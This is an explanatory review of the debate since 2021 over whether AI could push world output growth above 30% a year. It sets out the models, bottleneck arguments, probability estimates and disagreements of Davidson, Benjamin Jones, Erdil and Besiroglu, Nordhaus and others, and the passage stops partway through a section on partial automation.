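# Could AI drive growth above thirty percent a year? How the reviews since 2021 agree and differ

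## The thirty percent threshold and the argument under review

Economists and AI researchers use the term *explosive growth* for an increase in the world's real output of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. The argument that artificial intelligence could produce it uses fairly ordinary growth theory. If machines could do all the work that people do, an economy could use part of its output to make more workers, and in many standard models, growth then keeps speeding up. Since 2021 a foundation, two research institutes and several academic economists have reviewed this argument and reached different conclusions, partly because they disagree about the economy, but also in good part because they asked different questions.

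### Thirty percent a year

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. "Real" output is that total adjusted for inflation. Davidson (2021) explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that GWP also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, so it can rise because there are more people or because people are richer. Both have happened historically.

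An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles its output in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3%, roughly the world's average since 1900, that takes 23 years. At 30%, output doubles in 2.6 years and grows tenfold in 8.8 years, compared with 78 years for a tenfold increase at 3%. Davidson illustrates the difference with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. No large economy has come near 30% growth. China never sustained more than 10% a year, even while it was catching up with richer countries, according to Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021).

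The 30% threshold comes from work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and has no special significance in growth theory. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, defined "transformative" AI as AI that makes gross world product grow by roughly 20 to 30% a year, and put the chance of its arrival by 2100 at about 80%. Her colleague Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss such a high estimate, and set the threshold at 30%. Growth of 15% a year would fall below this threshold, even though it would double world output about every five years.

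Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened the definition by requiring real GWP in some year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes growth that only restores lost output. For example, if a war halved world output and the economy recovered in two years, it would grow about 41% a year but would not meet their definition.

### How output could feed on itself

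Davidson calls an input to production *accumulable* if more output leads to more of it. Machines and buildings, which economists call capital, are the clearest example because a society can invest part of what it produces and have more of them the next year. Capital alone cannot sustain growth, because each addition raises output less than the one before. In Davidson's example, giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would gain most raises output, but after ten billion, another billion makes little difference because hardly anyone is left to use them.

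Ideas, unlike machines and workers, are *non-rival*, which means one factory can use a solar panel design without taking it away from another. Paul Romer, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for work on growth, pointed this out in 1990. If someone copied every factory in the world together with its staff, output would double without any new ideas, because the copies could use the existing ones. If the stock of ideas doubled as well, each factory would also become more productive, and output would more than double. Economists call this *increasing returns to scale*.

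A worked example in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) shows why increasing returns make growth accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment raises every input to two units. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation. If technology stays at one unit, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is steady exponential growth.

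The example assumes that more output leads to more people, as well as more machines and research. This was roughly true for most of history, when better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson asks readers to imagine that every hundred new ideas let the population double. The first hundred might take a small population 3,000 years. As the population grew, the next hundred might take 1,000 years and the hundred after that only 300. The historical record broadly fits this pattern, since GWP growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

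This loop ended around 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, a change that demographers call the *demographic transition*. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population. Labour was no longer accumulable, and capital and ideas alone did not give increasing returns strong enough to keep growth accelerating. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since.

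AI could make labour accumulable again. If AI systems and robots could do any task a person can do, and do it more cheaply, total labour would be the sum of human and AI labour, and a society could increase the AI part by spending output on it. More ideas would bring more output, more output would pay for more AI workers, and those workers would have more ideas. Ideas seem to get harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. This slows the loop without necessarily stopping it, and Erdil and Besiroglu derive the numerical condition under which growth still accelerates.

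The historical half of the argument is less secure than the arithmetic. Most papers on very long-run growth treat the industrial revolution as a one-off change in how economies work, not as the result of a loop that had been accelerating for millennia. The ancient data cannot settle which account is right, and Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1500. The best independent evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by initial population, as the loop would imply, but five regions is a small sample. Even if the sceptics are right about the history, growth usually explodes in standard growth models, including those meant only for the twentieth century, when they include labour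 that people can build.

An extrapolation, more than this theory, prompted the first review. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted an equation with random shocks to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE, when it was about $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. In the fitted equation, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, so output becomes infinite at a finite date. The median year is 2047, give or take 16 years, and Davidson reports that the median for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043. Roodman did not believe output would become infinite and took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods. The technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), includes a version with natural resources that growth uses up, in which explosion can turn into collapse. The equation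 also fits worst in the periods that matter most, since growth was faster in the nineteenth century, and has been slower since 1990, than it would have predicted from earlier data. Davidson spent much of his early work on the 2021 report analysing this extrapolation, as the post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* recounts. His main objection in the report is that the extrapolation treats population as accumulable, which it has not been since about 1880. On that view, the dates mean little unless AI restores the link between output and the supply of labour.

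### When AI can do most tasks but not all

The argument so far assumes *full automation*, meaning AI and robots that can do all, or nearly all, economic tasks at a cost competitive with people. Much of the dispute between the reviews is about what happens if AI and robots fall somewhat short of that.

Growth economists distinguish a *growth effect*, which changes the growth rate permanently or at least for a long time, from a *level effect*, a one-time rise in output that produces fast growth only while it is happening. Automating a fixed set of tasks gives a level effect, and its size depends on how essential the remaining tasks are to production.

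The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one task or input can replace another. When σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a lack of another. When σ is below 1, the scarce tasks, called *bottlenecks*, limit output however abundant the rest become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prefer the term "weak links". In their example, an economy has an infinite supply of every task except one, so its output is just the output of that task.

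Erdil and Besiroglu put this into a standard formula. Output is

Y = A (∫ Iᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where Iᵢ is the amount of input, such as labour and machines, that goes into task i, A is overall productivity, and the integral adds up the tasks, numbered continuously from 0 to 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. At the start every task gets the same input I, and output is A × I. Now let AI supply unlimited input to all tasks except a share f. Infinity raised to a negative power is zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum, and only the share f still constrains output.

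The gain then depends on whether the people and machines that AI displaces move to the remaining tasks. If they don't, each remaining task still has input I, and output rises by a factor of f^(1/ρ). If they all do, each remaining task gets I/f, and output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which is 1/f times as large.

If f = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, AI cannot do a fifth of all tasks and ρ is −1. Output then rises fivefold if other inputs stay fixed and 25-fold if they can move between tasks. The technology is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the assumption about whether displaced workers and machines move to other tasks.

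This is easy to miss when comparing the reviews, because they do not all use the same version. Erdil and Besiroglu let inputs move between tasks, while Jones and Tonetti hold them fixed and write the gain as (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is the share of total spending that goes to the automated tasks. This is the first formula with f = 1 − s. Real economies presumably fall between the two. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research institute Epoch AI, treats the speed of movement as a separate assumption. The faster workers move into the remaining tasks, the weaker the bottleneck. Assuming perfectly free movement gives a relatively aggressive estimate, since an accountant, for example, does not become an electrician in a year.

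A large gain in output counts as explosive growth only if it arrives quickly enough. To average at least 30% a year, a G-fold gain must arrive within ln G / ln 1.3 years, which is about 6 years for the fivefold gain and 12 for the 25-fold gain. Spread over twenty years, the fivefold gain averages 8% a year and the 25-fold gain 17%. Both rates are extraordinary by past standards but well below the threshold. These are averages, so growth could still exceed 30% in a single year if the gain came in bursts.

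The answers are very sensitive to σ, as the following figures for f = 0.2 show.

| σ | Gain if other inputs stay put | Must arrive within | Gain if other inputs move | Must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2-fold | 2.6 years | 10-fold | 8.8 years |
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 6.1 years | 25-fold | 12.3 years |
| 0.7 | 43-fold | 14.3 years | 214-fold | 20.4 years |

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States, which run from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 because they argue that such estimates are too high for this purpose. When capital becomes cheaper, firms hand some tasks over from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look like better substitutes than the tasks themselves are. On the top row of the table, if inputs could not move, AI would have to take over four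 fifths of all tasks in under three years to produce explosive growth. On the bottom row, two decades would be enough if inputs moved freely.

The formula's assumption of unlimited input is an idealisation. If AI multiplied the input to automated tasks by ten instead, the fivefold gain in the example would shrink to about 3.6-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu also say they have no good information on what value of f is plausible, and they rate this argument below the ones that assume full automation.

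### The reviews and their questions

Some of the reviews estimate the chance of explosive growth by a certain date, which has to allow for the possibility that nobody builds AI capable of full automation. Others give a *conditional probability*, the chance of explosive growth if somebody does build it. The second number is naturally higher, and the two are not comparable. Several of the works give no probability.

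- Davidson, for Open Philanthropy in June 2021, asked how likely growth above 30% is by 2100, and found it plausible but far from certain.
- Benjamin Jones, an economist who commented on Davidson's report, took up in 2021 the question of whether its argument holds.
- Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, in a survey that dates from 2020, asked what existing growth models imply once AI enters them. The answers range from a moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time.
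- Erdil and Besiroglu, for Epoch AI in September 2023, asked whether widespread automation could speed growth up about tenfold, and how much weight each objection deserves.
- Epoch AI's *GATE*, from March 2025, is a model for working out how fast automation would proceed and output would grow under given assumptions.
- Jones and Tonetti, in March 2026, asked how much of past American growth came from automation and what the same process implies for the coming decades.
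- *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute and academic co-authors, asked how AI will affect the American economy. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or on policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records, and about 400 ordinary members of the public. Because the questions concern one country, the answers do not translate directly into a forecast for GWP.

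## Open Philanthropy's 2021 report by Tom Davidson

The report started as a check on Cotra's forecast that transformative AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Because she defined such AI by its effect on growth, economists could rule it out for this century if they had strong reasons to expect world output to keep growing at about 3% a year. Davidson looked for such reasons and found none. He claims only that economics does not rule out explosive growth, which is much weaker than predicting it.

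### Steady growth, explosive growth and ignorance

Output per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and Davidson's *standard story* extends that trend to 2100. The label also covers a marked slowdown or a rise to 4%. Economists mostly think this way. In the survey he cites, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in income per head would average below 5%. The *explosive growth story* extends the much longer record of world output, in which growth has sped up. People who hold the *ignorance story* trust neither trend. They don't know why growth rose in the past, so they can't be confident that it won't rise again.

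Based on the raw data alone, Davidson puts some weight on both the recent growth trend and the long-run one. He gives the recent trend more weight for the next few decades because its data are better, and the long-run trend more weight further out.

Growth theory then changes Davidson's outlook in a way he did not expect. Most models that economists use to project output to 2100 assume that technology improves at a constant rate, so they provide no evidence beyond the data. Models built to explain technological progress tend to produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value. With a slightly different value, growth accelerates or dies out. Davidson puts about 75% probability on the view behind *semi-endogenous* growth models, in which research drives technology, ideas get harder to find, and lasting growth needs ever more researchers. These models fit the twentieth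 century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially. But the United Nations expects population growth to slow, and the models then imply that incomes will grow more slowly too. Without advanced AI, Davidson mainly expects a slowdown, and he regards stagnation as a serious possibility.

The explosive growth story also fits recent data poorly. Roodman's equation gives a median of about 7% for growth in 2020, roughly twice the true rate. Davidson built a cruder model that starts from the actual current growth rate. It divides history into periods in which output rose by a factor of 1.6, records how the growth rate changed from each period to the next, and draws future changes at random from that record. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time output doubled. With extra weight on recent periods, the model gives a median date of 2093 for explosive growth, compared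 with Roodman's 2043, and a 15% chance that it never comes.

Davidson does not take these dates seriously as forecasts, with good reason. When he refitted Roodman's equation to shorter records, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 was still above 50% with data starting in 1300, but not with data starting in 1600. Much of the result therefore depends on centuries for which the figures are close to guesswork.

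### Three arguments for taking it seriously

The historical argument is that new ideas raised output, higher output supported a larger population, and more people produced more ideas. If AI restores this feedback loop, Davidson's default expectation is that growth will accelerate again.

He gets a similar answer from models that economists designed for the twentieth century. Suppose machines, including AI, can do all the work. Output is then Y = AK, where K is the stock of capital and A is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. If society invests a share s of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

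g = sA − δ.

If a quarter of output is invested and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth reaches 30% a year when each dollar of capital yields $1.40 of output. If technology keeps improving, A rises and growth speeds up further. Davidson thinks something like this would roughly require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in producing goods, doing research and putting new technology to use. The AI would not have to replace people perfectly.

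The argument from ignorance is that growth has risen a great deal over history, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to show that it can't rise again. This argument requires no model, and it holds even for people who reject the loop and see history as a few sudden jumps. The economist Robin Hanson, who takes that view, tentatively predicted another jump by 2100, after which output would double every two weeks or faster. Davidson doubts that anyone can date the next jump from so few earlier ones. Still, people who believe in past jumps can't rule out another without explaining what has changed.

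The historical argument and the one from modern models both depend on increasing returns to inputs that can be expanded by reinvesting output, so evidence against that mechanism would weaken both. That would leave the third argument, from ignorance, which can justify not ruling out explosive growth but gives little reason to expect it.

### The objections he finds unconvincing

Research seems to be getting harder, so one might expect growth not to accelerate. Growth economists often write the yearly improvement in technology as A^φ × X, where A is now the level of technology, X is research effort, and φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is below 1, technology needs ever more research to keep growing at a constant percentage rate. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that φ was −2.1 in the United States, which implies that returns to research diminish steeply.

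Davidson replies that AI would let research effort grow along with output, and that this can outrun the decline. In one of the models he examines, growth accelerates without limit if

β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ,

where α and β are roughly capital's shares in producing goods and in producing ideas. With φ rounded to −2, the right-hand side is 3. Capital's share is now about 0.4, which makes the left-hand side 0.67, so the model agrees with the absence of acceleration today. If capital could do all of labour's work, both shares might be 0.9, with the last tenth left for land and natural resources. The left-hand side is then 9. The tipping point is a share of 0.75 in both activities.

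The main text therefore lists diminishing returns among the unconvincing objections, but Appendix A puts them among the partly convincing ones. The appendix also deals with a harder case, from a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which machines do all the research but making goods still takes people. If φ is below zero, growth slows down even though research is fully automated. Davidson's preferred answer is that automated researchers would work out how to automate production as well. Perhaps they would, but only if the remaining physical work can be automated. With his arithmetic, Davidson answers the objection for a fully automated economy but not for a partly automated one.

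He also points out that returns to research can fall more slowly in some fields than in others. The estimate of φ is about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, far above the figure for the whole economy. If those fields determine how cheaply society can make more AI workers, the number of AI workers could grow explosively while most other research remained slow.

Another objection is that 30% growth is too far outside experience. Davidson answers that someone in 1750 could have dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds, since growth had never exceeded 0.3%. However, the tenfold rise to 3% took more than 150 years, and in 2021 only about 80 remained before the end of the century. He replies that the previous tenfold rise took some 6,000 years, so the intervals have been getting shorter. That trend is based on only two intervals, and one of them depends on ancient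 data that he himself distrusts. His reply is enough to rebut the claim that 30% growth is impossible, but it is weak evidence that it is likely.

Some of the models also imply infinite output at a finite date. Robert Solow, a founder of growth theory, complained that saying a quantity will exceed any bound "before Christmas" is a much stronger claim than saying it will do so eventually. Davidson treats this implication as a sign that the models stop applying at some point, as Newton's mechanics does near the speed of light. An economy would run into physical limits, and the question is how much growth comes first. In other models, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, and in still others the growth rate levels off.

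### Nordhaus's search for early signs

Davidson gives more weight to the absence of early signs. Before the industrial revolution had much effect on Britain's total output, manufacturing was already growing much faster than the rest of the economy. If world output were about to grow by 30% a year, some sector big enough to matter should already be growing that fast, and he found none.

The Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in American data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) uses "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in information technology make growth rise ever faster. Its model has two inputs, labour and *information capital*, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production and growth accelerates.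 If it is below 1, labour limits output and better computers eventually make no difference. In a simulation from the January 2017 draft (Nordhaus 2017), with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving capital by 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

Davidson counts seven tests. Five suggest that the economy is not moving towards explosive growth, and two suggest that it is moving there very slowly and would arrive around 2100. The 2017 draft lists slightly different tests from those Davidson describes, but it also has seven, with two positive results.

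| What an approaching singularity should look like | What the American data showed |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | No |
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Unclear, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly |
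| Capital is growing faster than output, by a widening margin | No |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly |
| Unmeasured gains from computing show up as faster productivity growth in other industries | No |

Nordhaus gets the date by extending a linear trend. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year, which is how he defines the singularity for this purpose, when capital receives about 80% of all income. Capital's share had recently been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. The same method applied to information capital gives a date more than a century away. A linear trend could make the date too late, because the process is supposed to accelerate. But the rise in capital's share may have little to do with computers. Nordhaus notes that some of it may come from housing or measurement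 errors.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth before 2040 was less likely than he had thought, but he hardly changed his view of the period from 2050 to 2100. The data ended in 2014, before modern machine learning had much effect on the economy, and nobody knows how many years of warning such data would give.

*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, comes closest to rerunning Nordhaus's tests. It follows 12 indicators, including three of his: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. In the update of 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. Real interest rates, rated neutral in an earlier version, were now rated mild. The lab found no decisive evidence overall, and growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity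 (output per unit of combined inputs) showed no break from the past.

The lab estimates the range in which each indicator would probably lie if it had stayed near its 2010 level. It calls the evidence mild if the indicator is at or above the 80th percentile of that range, and strong from the 95th. A slow upward trend will eventually be rated strong just by continuing, so the label means less than it seems to. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing old trends of this kind, and they closely resemble the two that Nordhaus found rising. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve indicators would be rated mild or strong. Six are, though several of them measure nearly the same thing.

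The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of whether capital is growing faster than output, which he expected to happen as a singularity approached. The lab argues that in an economy where machines make more machines, each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more output, so the ratio of capital to output would fall. If so, Nordhaus's original result is weaker, because he counted the slow fall in this ratio as evidence against a singularity.

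### Tasks that AI cannot do, and other brakes

Past automation did not speed up growth, which Davidson attributes to bottlenecks. Farms, for example, became vastly more productive, but once people had enough to eat, farming shrank to a small part of the economy, so further gains hardly affected total output.

Davidson accepts that one essential task that AI cannot do could have the same effect. He is less sure that such a task will exist, since people have a finite set of abilities and firms can reorganise work to avoid a step that holds them up. Customers may insist on a human carer or priest, but this would hold back the whole economy only if nearly all spending ended up going to human services. He doubts that every country would let its spending on weapons and resources fall to nothing while rivals kept theirs.

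Even a permanent bottleneck might not slow growth immediately. If carers are a small part of the economy when AI takes over most other work, output of everything else could grow rapidly for years before spending on care came to dominate. This would be a level effect, and its speed would depend on how fast automation and investment proceeded. Benjamin Jones, who co-developed the 2017 model, disputed this treatment of bottlenecks in his review of the report.

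The last group of objections concerns obstacles that growth models leave out. Governments may restrict AI, mines take time to open, physical experiments can't be rushed, and people need time to adjust. Davidson replies that the rewards for removing such obstacles would be enormous, and that it could be enough for a single country to remove them. He adds that large economies have already grown at 10% a year, that people run businesses growing at 30%, and that bacteria multiply much faster than that.

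Some of these comparisons are weak. A firm growing at 30% can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, but the world as a whole cannot. Bacteria show that physics permits fast growth in a complex system, but little more. Davidson calls the arguments on both sides inconclusive and speculative. He puts the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than 50%, though he says he has "spent very little time thinking about this issue". That is a large gap in a report of this length, because much depends on this number. He lists the question among those that need more research.

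### From above 10% to about 30%

In the main text, Davidson gives only lower bounds. He puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth follows if it does at more than one third. Multiplying the two gives a chance of more than 10% for explosive growth this century. His best guesses, in Appendix G, are considerably higher.

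| | Floor in the main text | Best guess in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time | Above 30% | About 45% |
| Explosive growth, given that AI | Above 1/3 | About 60% |
| Explosive growth by 2100, all told | Above 10% | About 30% |

A floor is a number Davidson is confident the probability exceeds, while his best guess is his single estimate of it. Someone who thinks a coin is probably fair but may be somewhat bent can consistently say that heads has "at least a 30% chance" and that it has "about 50%". Davidson needed only the floor to answer the original question, because a 10% chance is already too high to rule out transformative AI on economic grounds. He also trusts the floor more than his best guess, which he writes might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60% on another day.

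The 45% is the probability of developing a "virtual worker", AI that can do any job a top human worker could do remotely, by 2080. Davidson got it by averaging Cotra's forecast, a survey of AI researchers and an earlier estimate of his own, with most of the weight on Cotra's. The 60% combines an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth with a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck stops it. When he estimated the combined probability directly, he got about 75%. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about 28%, or 30% after rounding.

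The 30% probability is therefore unconditional. Erdil and Besiroglu's review for Epoch describes it as conditional on advanced AI, but the conditional figure in Davidson's appendix is 60%. Treating the 30% as conditional makes Davidson look half as confident about the economics as he was, and obscures how much of the figure depends on his 2021 forecast about AI. Someone who accepted his economics but thought a virtual worker was 90% likely by 2080 would put the probability at about 54%.

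The appendix also sets a stricter test than the main text. It counts growth as explosive only if output per person grows by more than 30% a year for over ten years, which means that average income would rise about fourteenfold. A single year above the threshold would not be enough. And explosive growth is not the outcome he thinks likeliest. He gives about 40% to growth in income per head of less than 1.5% a year, about 25% to something like the recent past, and about 8% to an increase that stops short of 30%. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounded them.)

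### Davidson's work since 2021

Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research organisation, and most of his work on growth there concerns AI that improves AI. Forethought's page *Tom Davidson* lists a series of articles from 2025 on a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems that do AI research make better AI systems, which then do the research faster. This takes up the part of the 2021 argument where returns to research seemed to fall least steeply. Others bring the subject back to the wider economy, among them *The Industrial Explosion*, written with Rose Hadshar, and *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*

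Davidson spent little time on bottlenecks in 2021, but later articles cover them directly. One from April 2025 is about whether a shortage of computing power would prevent a software intelligence explosion. Another, from September 2026, is titled *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*. Both are about progress in AI, which could be fast without making world output grow by 30% a year. No title up to October 2026 includes a new estimate for such growth, so the 2021 figures remain the ones to compare with the other reviews.

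## Benjamin Jones's review of the 2021 report and the dispute over bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, a growth economist at Northwestern University, reviewed Davidson's report, and the two then exchanged replies. *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* praises the report's account of how accumulable inputs drive growth but calls 30% growth very unlikely. Jones declined to give a probability to compare with Davidson's 60%. They disagree mostly about the economy, and much of the dispute is over how far a few slow tasks hold back everything else.

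### What past acceleration can show

Jones agrees that growth accelerated enormously. His argument, taken from a 1997 article by the economist Lant Pritchett, does not depend on ancient statistics. People cannot survive below some minimum of food and shelter, and average American income is now about 100 times that minimum. At 2% a year, income rises a hundredfold in about 230 years. If incomes had always grown that fast, people in the seventeenth century would have been too poor to survive, so earlier growth must have been much slower.

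Jones does not accept that the past tenfold rise in growth, from 0.3% to 3%, is a precedent for another one. He argues that the ratio depends almost entirely on the earlier growth rate, which nobody knows well. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. If it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. Measured in percentage points, growth has risen by about three, far less than the 27 needed to go from 3% to 30%.

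Davidson conceded that this weakened his argument, but replied that reasoning in percentage points would have wrongly ruled out 3% growth in 1600. He also proposed counting only growth rates that societies sustained while output doubled several times, which excludes rates near zero. That keeps the ratio finite, though the answer still depends on whether one extrapolates by adding or by multiplying.

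Jones also says that such growth would make people roughly a thousand times richer after 25 years, though the exact multiple is about 700. Because all of history has brought Americans only to 100 times the starvation threshold, he concludes that the world would need ten times history's gains in 25 years. This conclusion is too strong because gains multiply. A hundredfold gain followed by a tenfold gain makes a thousandfold gain, which is one and a half times history's gain on a proportional scale.

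Davidson objected to the comparison for a different reason. Before 1500, better technology mostly let more people live on the same land, so income per person understates past progress. He preferred to say that ten years of 30% growth would bring roughly as much progress as the last hundred years did. Jones accepted that he might have overstated the point.

### New machines, old owners and millionaires

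Doubling productivity every two and a half years would almost certainly require new kinds of equipment, and Jones doubts that societies could install it in time. The move from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and new skills, and left few stables and coach drivers. A thousandfold gain might mean something like underground railways that cross the United States in a minute. These would make today's aircraft and pilots' skills worthless, so aircraft owners and pilots would try to stop them. Governments already struggle with displaced workers at ordinary growth rates, and most people live in countries that do not make full use of existing technology.

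Davidson looked for ways to reach very high output without this upheaval. Some people consume more than $1 million a year, while world output per person is about $10,000. If AI let everyone live like those people, output would rise a hundredfold, and if that took 18 years, growth would be about 30% a year. He thought this would not need much new infrastructure. That is doubtful, since eight billion people living this way would need far more houses and cars, even if the kinds they needed already exist.

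Jones objected that this had become a different theory. Models of AI and growth describe the technological frontier, but poor countries are mostly far behind it, which economists usually blame on insecure property rights, corruption and conflict. Davidson had not explained how AI would fix those. Davidson replied that skills matter too. Skilled people who move to poor countries typically earn nearly as much as they would in rich ones, which suggests that plentiful expert labour from AI would raise incomes there. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people tend to move when they already have a well-paid job arranged.

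His other route was through services. If AI could learn as well as the best humans, which he called a very strong assumption, it could study medicine, law, teaching or engineering from online material, and firms could then run as many copies as they liked. Where the law required a qualified person, that person might only sign off the work. AI could also guide plumbers and factory workers on the job, and later direct robots. But Jones thought that doctors, lawyers and unionised government workers would resist, and that if the law still required a human signature, the signing would become the bottleneck. Davidson agreed that resistance could cause long delays but did not think it could be permanent, because once one region allowed full automation, others would either copy it or be outgrown by it.

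### The combine harvester and the self-driving car

Jones thought that even without political resistance, the services AI provided would become too cheap to matter much. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent. Industries that improve slowly keep their high prices and come to dominate the economy. Davidson's report also describes this pattern, which economists call *Baumol's cost disease* after William Baumol, who wrote about it in 1967.

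Computing is the more awkward example for anyone who expects AI to speed up growth. Under the trend known as Moore's law, the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year for decades. Computers have spread into nearly every kind of production and research, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Charles Jones makes the same point about transistors in *AI and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many as people could use in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. He co-developed the model behind Benjamin Jones's argument, but he considers it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, with bottlenecks slowing the acceleration.

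Benjamin Jones adds that automating every task would lead to explosive growth only if more machines also produced more of what people want. Self-driving cars replace the driver, but doubling the number of cars does not get anyone across town faster, and the extra traffic may slow everyone down. A large gain in transport would require inventing a much faster way to travel. Adding machines has much the same limits when it comes to mending a broken bone or serving a good meal.

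Invention also has bottlenecks. Infinitely many theories fit any set of facts, so scientists need new facts to choose between theories, and experiments take time. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for someone to build one. Jones's 2021 remark that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work is now out of date, but his argument about experiments does not depend on it.

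Davidson did not discuss the self-driving car in his replies, but in the report he answers the general worry that some essential task will reach a physical limit. He points out that an economy can grow quickly even after technology stops improving, as long as machines can make more machines. He also finds it surprising, if such limits are common, that none of the economy's many tasks has yet permanently stopped productivity growth. This answer is stronger against hard physical limits than against Jones's example, in which even an unlimited number of machines would not shorten the passenger's trip.

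### The model behind the bottleneck view

Jones's argument rests on the 2017 paper he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. Output again comes from many tasks, with σ below 1. People do the tasks that nobody has automated, and capital does the rest. If a share β of tasks is automated, the capital stock K is spread evenly over those tasks and the labour force L over the others, so that

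Y = A [β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to capital. But as capital accumulates, automated goods become cheap, and Baumol's effect lowers their share of spending, and with it capital's share of income. These opposing effects could explain why two centuries of automation have not pushed capital's share towards 100%.

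In one of their examples, the economy automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year and there is no other technical progress. Growth is steady. The share of tasks left to people approaches zero, but capital's share of income settles at about one third, and workers, who are all employed in the few remaining tasks, still earn about two thirds.

In this example, growth eventually equals the rate at which the remaining tasks are automated, divided by 1 − σ. With σ = 0.5, automating about 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives 2% growth, and 30% growth would take about 12% a year. Investment would also have to keep up. The model therefore allows 30% growth, depending on how fast automation proceeds and whether it ever stops with tasks left to automate. Aghion and colleagues assume a pace of automation because, they say, economists do not know enough to settle how it responds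 to research.

Davidson's report uses the same model. Growth would keep rising, without automation ever being complete, if technology kept improving and the economy automated a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year, such as half in the first year, two thirds in the second and three quarters in the third. Davidson does not predict this, but thinks it may be about as plausible as automating a constant fraction each year. If some tasks can never be automated, however, any burst of growth must end.

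### If AI could do half of all tasks

In their second round, Jones and Davidson estimated how large that burst could be. Jones cited a calculation he had recently done for another paper. It showed that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50% at the usual value of the bottleneck parameter. Davidson replied that a standard value was ρ = −½, or σ = 2/3, and that output would then rise fourfold.

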